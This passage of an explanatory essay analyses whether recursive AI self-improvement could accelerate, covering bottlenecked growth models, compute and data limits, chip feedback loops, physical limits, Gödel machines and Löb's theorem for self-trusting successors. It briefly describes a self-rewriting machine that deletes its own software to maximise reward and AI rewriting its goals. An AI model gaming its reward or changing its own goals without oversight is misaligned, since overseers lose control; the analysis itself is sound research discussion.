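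A spurt can end long before the system gets near its ceiling. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and *qr* is 1, so that an AI able to improve everything would keep accelerating. The next table compares that AI with one that can't improve the parts that made up 5 percent of the original cost. The growth rate starts at 1 in each column.

| Overall efficiency | Growth rate if AI improves everything | Growth rate if 5 percent stays fixed |
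|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

If 5 percent of the system cannot be improved, efficiency can rise at most 20-fold, and growth is fastest when it has risen only fourfold. An observer who saw the acceleration up to that point would have trouble telling this system from one that could improve every part of itself.

These calculations assume that nobody improves the neglected part. In practice, people would keep working on it, and the whole system would eventually improve at their pace. If engineers double *A*₁ every year, *A* will eventually double every year too, however fast *A*₂ improves. AI would cause a one-time jump in *A* without changing its long-run growth rate.

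The formula also assumes that the system needs both processes. But a new design sometimes removes a bottleneck that nobody could have improved much. Earlier language models processed text one word after another, which limited how much parallel hardware could speed up their training. The transformer, the design behind today's models, can process a whole passage at once during training. A superintelligent AI might get around many bottlenecks this way. If so, it wouldn't need to improve every existing part, but it would need enough control over the whole design to replace the parts it couldn't improve.

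### Parts with little room left

A component close to its limit, like merge sort, can hold back even an AI with full access and unlimited skill. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of its maximum possible efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

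Suppose such a kernel accounts for 10 percent of a system's cost, and an AI doubles the kernel's efficiency and, implausibly, makes everything else free. The kernel still costs 5 percent of the original total, so the overall gain is 20-fold. An AI that couldn't improve the parts responsible for 5 percent of the original cost would face the same limit.

The premise is true of this AI, since it has improved every part as far as possible. So the premise doesn't imply unlimited improvement. Unlimited improvement would also require every essential part to have plenty of room for improvement.

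### Free-riding on human design

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out an older, informal argument about partial self-improvement in a 2022 reply to Soares and Bensinger's *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* In this argument, early AI systems can improve some parts of their own design but not all. They progress rapidly at first, then slow down because they rely on human-designed parts that they cannot improve. Eventually an AI can improve enough parts, though not all, for returns to increase. Progress then accelerates without further human effort, which also enables the AI to improve more parts.

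Christiano attributed this view to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who he believed expected AI to cross a critical threshold and then leave human research behind. He himself thought it more likely that AI would automate research piece by piece while people still contributed to the rest, so that progress would speed up over years. He expected returns to be increasing well before any dramatic takeoff, so people could forecast the takeoff from the trends. Soares replied that he put more weight on other thresholds, such as whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes conflated those with the threshold for self-improvement.

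Soares and Bensinger had also written that an AI with a complicated, messy mind might invent catastrophically dangerous technology before it could improve itself much. In that case, whether the AI was dangerous would not depend on either stage of the argument.

The slowdown in the argument closely resembles the end of a growth spurt. The later acceleration is harder to assess because it depends on how many parts count as "enough".

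### When enough parts will do

If each part adds to the total time or compute needed, and the AI can't redesign the system to avoid a bottleneck, unlimited improvement requires improving every part. But gains can also multiply. If a better learning method halves the number of training steps and a better kernel makes each step twice as fast, training takes a quarter of the time. An AI that finds only one of these improvements still halves the training time.

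In the earlier example of 30 sublevels with a 20 percent gain each, an AI that can improve only 29 of them still gets a 198-fold improvement, compared with 237-fold for all 30.

When gains multiply in this way, a partial loop can also sustain itself. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in every part the AI can improve raises *A* by *w* percent, with *w* constant. Acceleration then sustains itself if *p* + *wqr* > 1. With *p* at 0.4 and *qr* at 1, as before, *w* has to exceed 0.6. An AI therefore keeps accelerating if the parts it can improve have a combined weight of 0.7, but not if their combined weight is 0.5. Nobody has measured *w* for a real system.

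Most real systems probably combine both patterns. Separate stages, such as generating practice problems and then training on them, each add to the total resources required. Within a stage, gains often multiply. An AI that could improve most of its parts might therefore accelerate for a long time before an unimproved stage required enough resources to stop the acceleration.

Loops can also support each other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the efficiency of training a model from the efficiency of running it (inference). More efficient inference lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve training. Better training produces more capable models, which can make inference even more efficient.

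Suppose the training loop has a total elasticity of 0.7 and the inference loop 0.6. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, because their elasticities fall short of 1 by 0.3 and 0.4. Together they can if the product of their effects on each other exceeds the product of the two shortfalls, which is 0.12. Effects of 0.5 in one direction and 0.3 in the other would be enough, because their product is 0.15.

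Access to one more component could make self-improvement accelerate when it would otherwise have died out, even if AI's work on that component looks unimpressive in isolation. This is a good reason to take the later stage of the argument seriously. It also means that testing components one at a time could underestimate an AI that can change several of them. Revenue that pays for more chips and data adds more feedback loops of this kind.

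### Improvements that an AI can't reach

An AI might also be able to change every component of its design but find only the shallow improvements in each. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an algorithm's possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans pick slowly but can reach every apple, while an AI agent picks quickly but only up to a certain height. If 60 percent of the improvements are within the agent's reach, it cannot find the other 40 percent however long it works.

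When people take over again, each hour of their work removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as before. The agent has given them a head start but hasn't made them faster. The same thing happened when AI could improve only one of two algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues' main case study is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 in the least time. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records. One human invention, a training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21 percent. Of two contributions from AI systems, one replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2 percent, and the other merged two chip operations and saved about 0.9 percent. When METR paid for longer agent runs on the same problem, progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a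 sign that the inference loop is currently weak.

These results come from agents available by July 2026. They fit the model, but they provide little evidence about how far a superintelligence could get, since the model allows each generation to get further than the last.

In a second version of the model, the agent eats the apples and grows. Each extra centimetre of reach brings in enough apples to make the next generation *k* centimetres taller, where *k* is the density of apples at the agent's current height multiplied by the height that each apple adds. If *k* is 0.8, an initial gain of one centimetre leads to a total gain of five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), and then growth stops. If *k* is above 1, each generation gains more than the last and no longer needs human help. Christiano's summary uses the same letter for the critical threshold.

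In this version, which Cunningham and Shetty present only as a proof of concept, the density of apples can vary with height. An agent could grow quickly through the dense lower branches and then stop at a bare stretch of trunk, so passing the threshold once doesn't guarantee staying above it. The agent might need only one deep human idea to get across.

They also expect some components to have more easy improvements than others. Prompts and scaffolds probably have many, because an agent can try a change cheaply and see at once whether it helped. The main training run of a large model probably has fewer, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. On this view, what an AI can improve depends largely on how hard it is to evaluate changes.

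### Narrow and broad capabilities

In the model so far, an AI that gets better at AI research also gets better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues relax this assumption by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while broad capabilities lagged behind, for example because practical skills depend on data that nobody has collected.

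Whether broad capabilities accelerate depends partly on how *A*'s effect on them changes as *A* rises. Suppose the feedback loops sum to 1.2, so algorithmic progress is accelerating, and each 1 percent rise in *A* weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up.

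Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably cover mathematics, games and much of software development, where answers are easy to check.

An AI might improve every one of its components, as judged by research benchmarks, and still lack the broad capabilities that a superintelligence also needs. But the division between narrow and broad is artificial, as the economists acknowledge. While trying to improve its benchmark score, an AI could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

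### An estimate for 2026

To see where current AI stands, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to *A* > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that *A* and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1.

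They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their estimate, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency (*A*) adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, so gaining one point takes a rise of about 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15). With a return to research of 1, progress accelerates only if that one-point gain also raises research productivity by more than 15 percent.

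Nobody has measured that effect properly, so they made a rough calculation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

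By this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. The 9 percent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains. Research also needs computing power, so making people four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research. They cite an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research is proportional to its cost, the 9 percent falls to about 3 percent.

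But the effect could have risen steeply over the 16 points without the average showing it. The economists think the effect is likely increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, productivity would have risen 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold, but adjusting for labour's share would reduce that to about 6 percent.

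The threshold is uncertain too. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, *A* grows tenfold a year when every source of algorithmic progress is counted. If they had used that figure and left the rest unchanged, the threshold would have been about 7 percent, and the 9 percent would have exceeded it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

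Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR in July 2026, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They did not think any argument that an acceleration would fizzle out was overwhelming, and they said they could not rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. That level of confidence seems right, because using a different published estimate for one input is enough to reverse the result.

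Better data would help, but this calculation treats *A* as a single number. If a laboratory found next year that each point of capability raised its research productivity by 20 percent, it would have good evidence that progress was accelerating. To tell whether the acceleration was temporary, it would also need to know which components AI was improving, how much further they could improve, and what share of the cost the other components made up.

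## Compute, data, chips and time as limits

An AI cannot get everything it needs to improve by rewriting software. Researchers, human or AI, have to test their ideas on a limited stock of chips. Training runs take weeks or months, some data exists only in the outside world, and factories have to make any better chips. An AI with full access to its own design would still face these limits, at least at first.

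### How far labour can replace experiments

Experimental compute is the computing power that a laboratory spends on testing ideas rather than on the final training run of a product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour while its experimental compute stays the same. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rough formula:

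research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress would then be about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55 ≈ 3.5). If compute also rose tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. The formula covers only algorithmic progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't speed up, so overall AI progress would be about 2.7 times as fast (⅔ × 3.5 + ⅓).

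In this formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. But labour and compute might instead be complements, like cooks and ovens. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes

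research progress = 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

Under Amdahl's law, if extra labour cannot speed up half of the original work, ten times the labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double the speed.

The next table adds an intermediate case with an elasticity of 0.83, from Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Compute is fixed in every case.

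| Research labour | Speed of progress, elasticity 1 (Greenblatt) | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 12.6 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| without limit | no ceiling | approaches 32 | approaches 2 |

The cases hardly differ when labour doubles, so a laboratory's researchers could become somewhat more productive for years without the laboratory learning which formula is right. The cases differ greatly after a hundredfold increase, which is closer to what a superintelligence would bring. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. He also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With ten times the labour, progress would be 2 times as fast under the first and 5 times as fast under the second.

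These formulas all treat a superintelligent researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. That could be badly wrong, because a superintelligent researcher might choose experiments so well that it needed far fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to any formula, because its shape depends on the returns to intelligence, which nobody understands well.

### Why the estimates conflict

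Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from AI companies' hiring and compute purchases. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu gathered wages, headcounts and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

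As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, AI companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Whitfill and Wu therefore first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, well above 1, the level above which one can readily replace the other. But the best models also grew over the period, so a test at close to full scale needed more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, because the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages and companies had still spent a growing share of their money on compute. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

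Neither number is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant in a calculation meant to measure their importance. The estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute implies a ratio of research to training compute 27 times as high as theirs. If their ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not change, but if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, both numbers could be wrong.

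The two estimates conflict mainly because they assume different sizes for a useful experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from a model the size of GPT-3, better algorithms reduce the compute that experiment needs every year, until it can run on a laptop. If they need a test near the size of the best current model, better algorithms don't let a laboratory with a fixed number of chips run more of these tests, because they make the test and the final model more efficient in the same proportion.

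Researchers can partly get around the compute limit by extrapolating from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed factor like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It raises the limit once, and AIs would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to keep raising it.

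If labour and experiments are complements and compute is fixed, adding AI researchers eventually stops speeding up research. Research could then keep accelerating only if past discoveries made new ones easier fast enough without any help from AI (*p* above 1, as defined earlier). Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the measurements of *p* so far support their view.

Some forecasts assume, rather than estimate, how much experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), treat it as the only input. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. They chose the assumption because it was plausible and kept the mathematics simple. At the other extreme, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence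 Explosion* (2026) leaves out experimental compute, but acknowledges that it could still hold progress back.

### Algorithms that need large computers

Even with unlimited experiments, an AI on fixed hardware might find few worthwhile improvements. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing innovations one at a time from small models. These tests, together with results from other papers, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help large models more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study estimates that training efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a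 year at the largest scale.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a few such changes.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 5, capability is 50. Raising efficiency to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising it to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the better algorithms need more compute.

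They also give a good reason not to project this pattern onto a self-improving AI. Companies have been buying more compute every year, so they have had much more incentive to look for algorithms that work at large scale than for ones that make the most of a small budget. An AI confined to fixed hardware would look for the second kind, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to what such an AI would find, though good algorithms for fixed hardware may not exist.

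### Ways around scarce compute

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report mentioned earlier, think scarce compute would slow a software-only acceleration but might well not prevent it. They measure returns to research as the number of times software doubles in efficiency or capability each time the total research effort to date doubles. If AIs do all the research, progress accelerates when this number is above 1.

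Past estimates range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. After adding gains that these estimates exclude, such as better scaffolds, Eth and Davidson guess that the value for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because the estimates come from years when researchers' compute was growing.

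Outcomes differ greatly across that range. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software improves 13-fold in a year. With returns of 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite improvement in about three and a half months.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways to do more with the same chips. They could check experiments for bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need less compute than training a new model. Small experiments can be informative too: OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

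These are good reasons to expect large gains at first, but weaker reasons to expect gains to continue indefinitely, since a laboratory can eliminate its wasted experiments only once. It is also easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger scale than to predict which of two new designs will perform better at that scale.

Training takes time as well as compute. If each generation of AI needs months of training before it can help to design the next, each cycle of improvement will take at least that long. Forethought suggests that laboratories could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. If the first run took two months and each later run took 20 percent less time than the one before, any number of generations would fit into ten months. This result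 depends mainly on the assumption that runs can keep getting shorter. Tests of a model's behaviour over long tasks, for instance, might not get shorter at the same rate.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used these considerations to forecast the pace of software progress. They assumed that full automation would initially speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, and that the returns to research were between 0.4 and 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI would then make more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. These probabilities depend on judgements about inputs that nobody has measured well, so they mainly reflect the authors' own uncertainty.

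Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the whole literature. Existing estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1. Researchers often measure effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Counting only one company's staff and chips also misses what the company learned from outsiders.

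A company could settle much of this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues recommend such trials but expect them to be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might not distinguish the three cases in the table above, because doubling labour makes progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast in all of them. A trial with ten times the labour, supplied by AI agents, would distinguish them much more easily.

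### Data

An AI can produce some of its own training data where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and games like Go.

The extent to which data would limit self-improvement depends on what drove past progress. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might be due to better data, and the researcher Beren Millidge has argued the same. Cunningham and colleagues write that filtering the text used in early training seems to give a one-time boost, whereas AI could help build an ever larger supply of the practice tasks used in later training. They also cite earlier research according to which most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck.

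Other data comes only from events that haven't happened yet. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents relapses for five years can run more trials at once, or look for an early sign that predicts the result, but a direct answer takes five years. A superintelligence could presumably learn more from existing evidence, but not everything.

AI research needs relatively little data of this sort, since a training run produces its own measurements. Scarce data therefore seems less likely to stop an AI from improving its learning method than from becoming good at medicine or management.

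### Three loops with different delays

Hardware is the clearest example of a component that an AI could redesign but would then have to wait for. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better software for existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and produce more chips.

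Some improvements take much longer than others. A new scaffold can be in use within hours, and a newly trained model can be in use within months. A new chip often takes a year or more to design, then months to manufacture and test. A new factory for advanced chips usually takes at least two years to build and equip, and depends on machines that very few companies can make.

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and 6 months to manufacture and test. An AI that produced the design instantly would shorten the cycle from 24 months to 6, so new generations would arrive at most four times as often. Further improvement in the AI's design skill could make each generation better, but it wouldn't make them arrive sooner. To shorten the remaining 6 months, the AI would have to change how the chips are manufactured and tested.

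Hardware research has nevertheless been productive. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of total research effort, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI, though both figures may be too high. At five halvings per doubling, each halving takes about 15 percent more effort than the last, close to the 14 percent calculated earlier from the history of Moore's law. The chip-technology loop therefore seems to have higher returns than the software loop, but a much longer delay. A software loop could slow down for lack of compute, then speed up again a year or two later when better chips arrived.

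AI already contributes to chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months. Google used the method for its own AI chips. Other researchers who tried to reproduce the work found that conventional methods often did better, and Google replied that these researchers had skipped an essential training step.

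In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that tests and improves the programs it writes, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming AI chip. Engineers checked the change and adopted it, although the company's ordinary design software had independently found the same inefficiency. Both systems improved part of the chip's design, but neither controlled whether or when the factory made the chips.

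### Buying more compute

The discussion so far has assumed fixed compute, but AI companies buy more every year. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies Greenblatt's formula to this growth. If compute triples in a year, research becomes 1.6 times as fast even with no extra labour. If compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would become about five times as fast. The size of compute's contribution is already in dispute. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) attributes much less of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI than METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does.

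Better AI can also fund more compute, because a company with a more capable model earns more and can buy more chips to train the next model and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show how this reinvestment can restart a self-improvement loop that would otherwise stall.

Take the earlier example in which AI did all the research and progress still petered out, with *p* at 0.4, *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8. Let *y* be the percentage by which revenue rises when capabilities rise by 1 percent, and suppose the company puts its revenue into compute. Suppose also that 1 percent more training compute raises capabilities by 0.8 percent, and that 1 percent more compute for research speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3 percent. Acceleration then sustains itself if

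*qr*/(1 − *p*) + 0.8*y* + 0.3*ry*/(1 − *p*) > 1

With these numbers, the condition is 0.67 + 0.8*y* + 0.4*y* > 1, where *y* is the percentage increase in revenue from 1 percent more capability. The terms on the left are the contributions of better algorithms, larger training runs and more research compute. The condition holds if *y* is above 0.28. If *y* is 0.3, a loop that was dying out starts to accelerate, even though the AI is no better at research than before.

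The calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn money into working chips. It also assumes that the company's purchases don't raise the price of compute, which is reasonable for one company but much less so for a whole industry. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so sharply accelerating compute production would require dramatic changes to the economy.

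According to the same article, most of the world's AI compute probably belongs to, or serves, somebody other than the leading laboratories. One of them could therefore partly avoid this limit for a while by outbidding other users instead of waiting for new factories. The gain would be limited. If the leading laboratories used a third of all AI compute, for example, taking over the rest would only triple their supply.

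Investors pay for most of what AI laboratories spend, so money can also arrive before revenue does. A convincing demonstration of self-improvement might attract enough investment to speed up the loop years before customers paid for it, and a loss of confidence could slow the loop while the technology was still improving. Local opposition can also limit the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

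### Physical limits

Every self-improvement loop must eventually slow down as it approaches the limits of physics. Nobody knows where the limit is for software. Forethought sees no reason to think that this limit is only slightly above human ability, since humans were merely the first animals on Earth able to do science. An AI that automates research will also probably need far more computation in training than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

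Physics allows at least a rough estimate of how much more efficient chips can become. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation at its rated speed, or roughly 240 million times as much. But a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips can become about 240,000 times as efficient before they reach Landauer's limit. That would take 18 doublings, or 36 years at one doubling every two years. An AI that sped up chip research and manufacturing tenfold would reach the limit in less than four years. Circuits that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient, but engineers have not built practical ones.

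The number of chips also has room to grow. If AI uses 50 gigawatts of power, one percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about 35,000 times as much. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and if power use grew at that rate, it would reach this level in about nine years. Growth would almost certainly slow long before then, because people or robots would first have to build the power stations and factories.

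## Whether a system could trust, and would want, a redesigned version of itself

An AI with unlimited chips would still have to decide which changes to make to itself. Changes to its evaluator or its goals are the hardest to decide on, because the AI then has to assess a system that will make judgements differently than it does.

### The Gödel machine

The most complete proposal for giving a system control over every part of its own design is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world and collects rewards, while the other searches for proofs about the whole machine. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, a formula that scores possible futures.

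The machine searches for a proof that running a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The expected utility of continuing to search accounts for every rewrite the machine might find later, so it won't make a small improvement now if waiting for a larger one has higher expected utility.

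The machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. It may also improve its hardware. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life spends ten years building faster computers. If it received no rewards during those years and its later rewards were proportional to its speed, the new computers would only have to be a little over 11 percent faster to make up for the lost rewards (100 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.11).

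Sometimes the best rewrite makes the machine less capable. If it gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. This is an improvement as measured by reward, though few people would consider it one.

The need for proof limits which improvements the machine can make. Some proofs are easy, such as a proof that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment the change takes. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some improvements because it can't prove they would help.

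Many other proofs exist but take too long to find. The initial searcher tries short programs that might generate a proof, and gives longer programs less time. A program of 20 instructions, drawn from a set of ten, gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the total time. If it needs 1,000 steps to generate the proof, the whole search takes roughly 10²³ steps, or 3,000 years at a trillion steps a second. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was worthwhile.

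Today's most valuable improvements to AI are also hard to put into this form. Whether a new learning method will produce a better language model depends on its training text, its tasks and its users, and nobody has good axioms for those. Schmidhuber proposes including axioms about probability. That makes a proof possible in principle, but the proof is only as reliable as the probabilities someone put in.

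### Löb's theorem

A machine that relies on proofs has a further problem if its successor relies on them too. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T can prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can also prove P itself.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can also prove P itself. If T could prove this for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

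The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and that the assumption "P is false" is added to T. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove P. This is equivalent to proving that "P is false" doesn't contradict T, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves P.

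### Why an agent can't simply trust its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that share its essential properties, so the same pattern repeats in each generation.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam and has to keep the water below ten metres. It moves a gate only after proving in T that the move is safe. It has now designed a faster controller that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Before switching over, it tries to prove that the new controller is safe:

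1. The new controller will make a move only if T proves that the move is safe.
2. If T proves that a move is safe, the move is safe.
3. So every move the new controller makes will be safe.

Step 1 is a fact about the controller's code, but Löb's theorem applies to step 2, so T can prove step 2 for a given move only if T can already prove that the move is safe. The AI therefore can't complete the argument for moves it hasn't examined, even though the controller follows the same rule that the AI trusts in its own decisions. The AI couldn't approve an exact copy of itself this way either.

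If the dam had only four gate positions, the AI could check each one and would not need step 2. But the point of a better controller is to find moves the AI would not have found or had time to check.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to give the AI a stronger proof system than its successor's. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, and define T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An AI that reasons in T₁ can complete the argument for a controller that uses T, and one that reasons in T₂ can approve one that uses T₁. Starting from T₁₀₀, this allows 100 generations, but each has a weaker proof system than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor like itself.

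Yudkowsky pointed out that a system can also trust its successors too much. Suppose designers give every generation unlimited trust in the next, and an agent's only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or leave the job to another trustworthy successor, so it needn't press the button itself. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

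Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found a compromise that lets certain proof-based agents approve successors like themselves if they can prove that their environment is well behaved in some basic ways. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that a causal graph with a specific structure is one such environment. A causal graph is a diagram of which events affect which others. An AI in the real world would have to prove that its surroundings met these conditions.

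A more promising approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when it had the chance.

Demski and colleagues prove a simple theorem about an agent that chooses its plan for every possible situation in a single calculation. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

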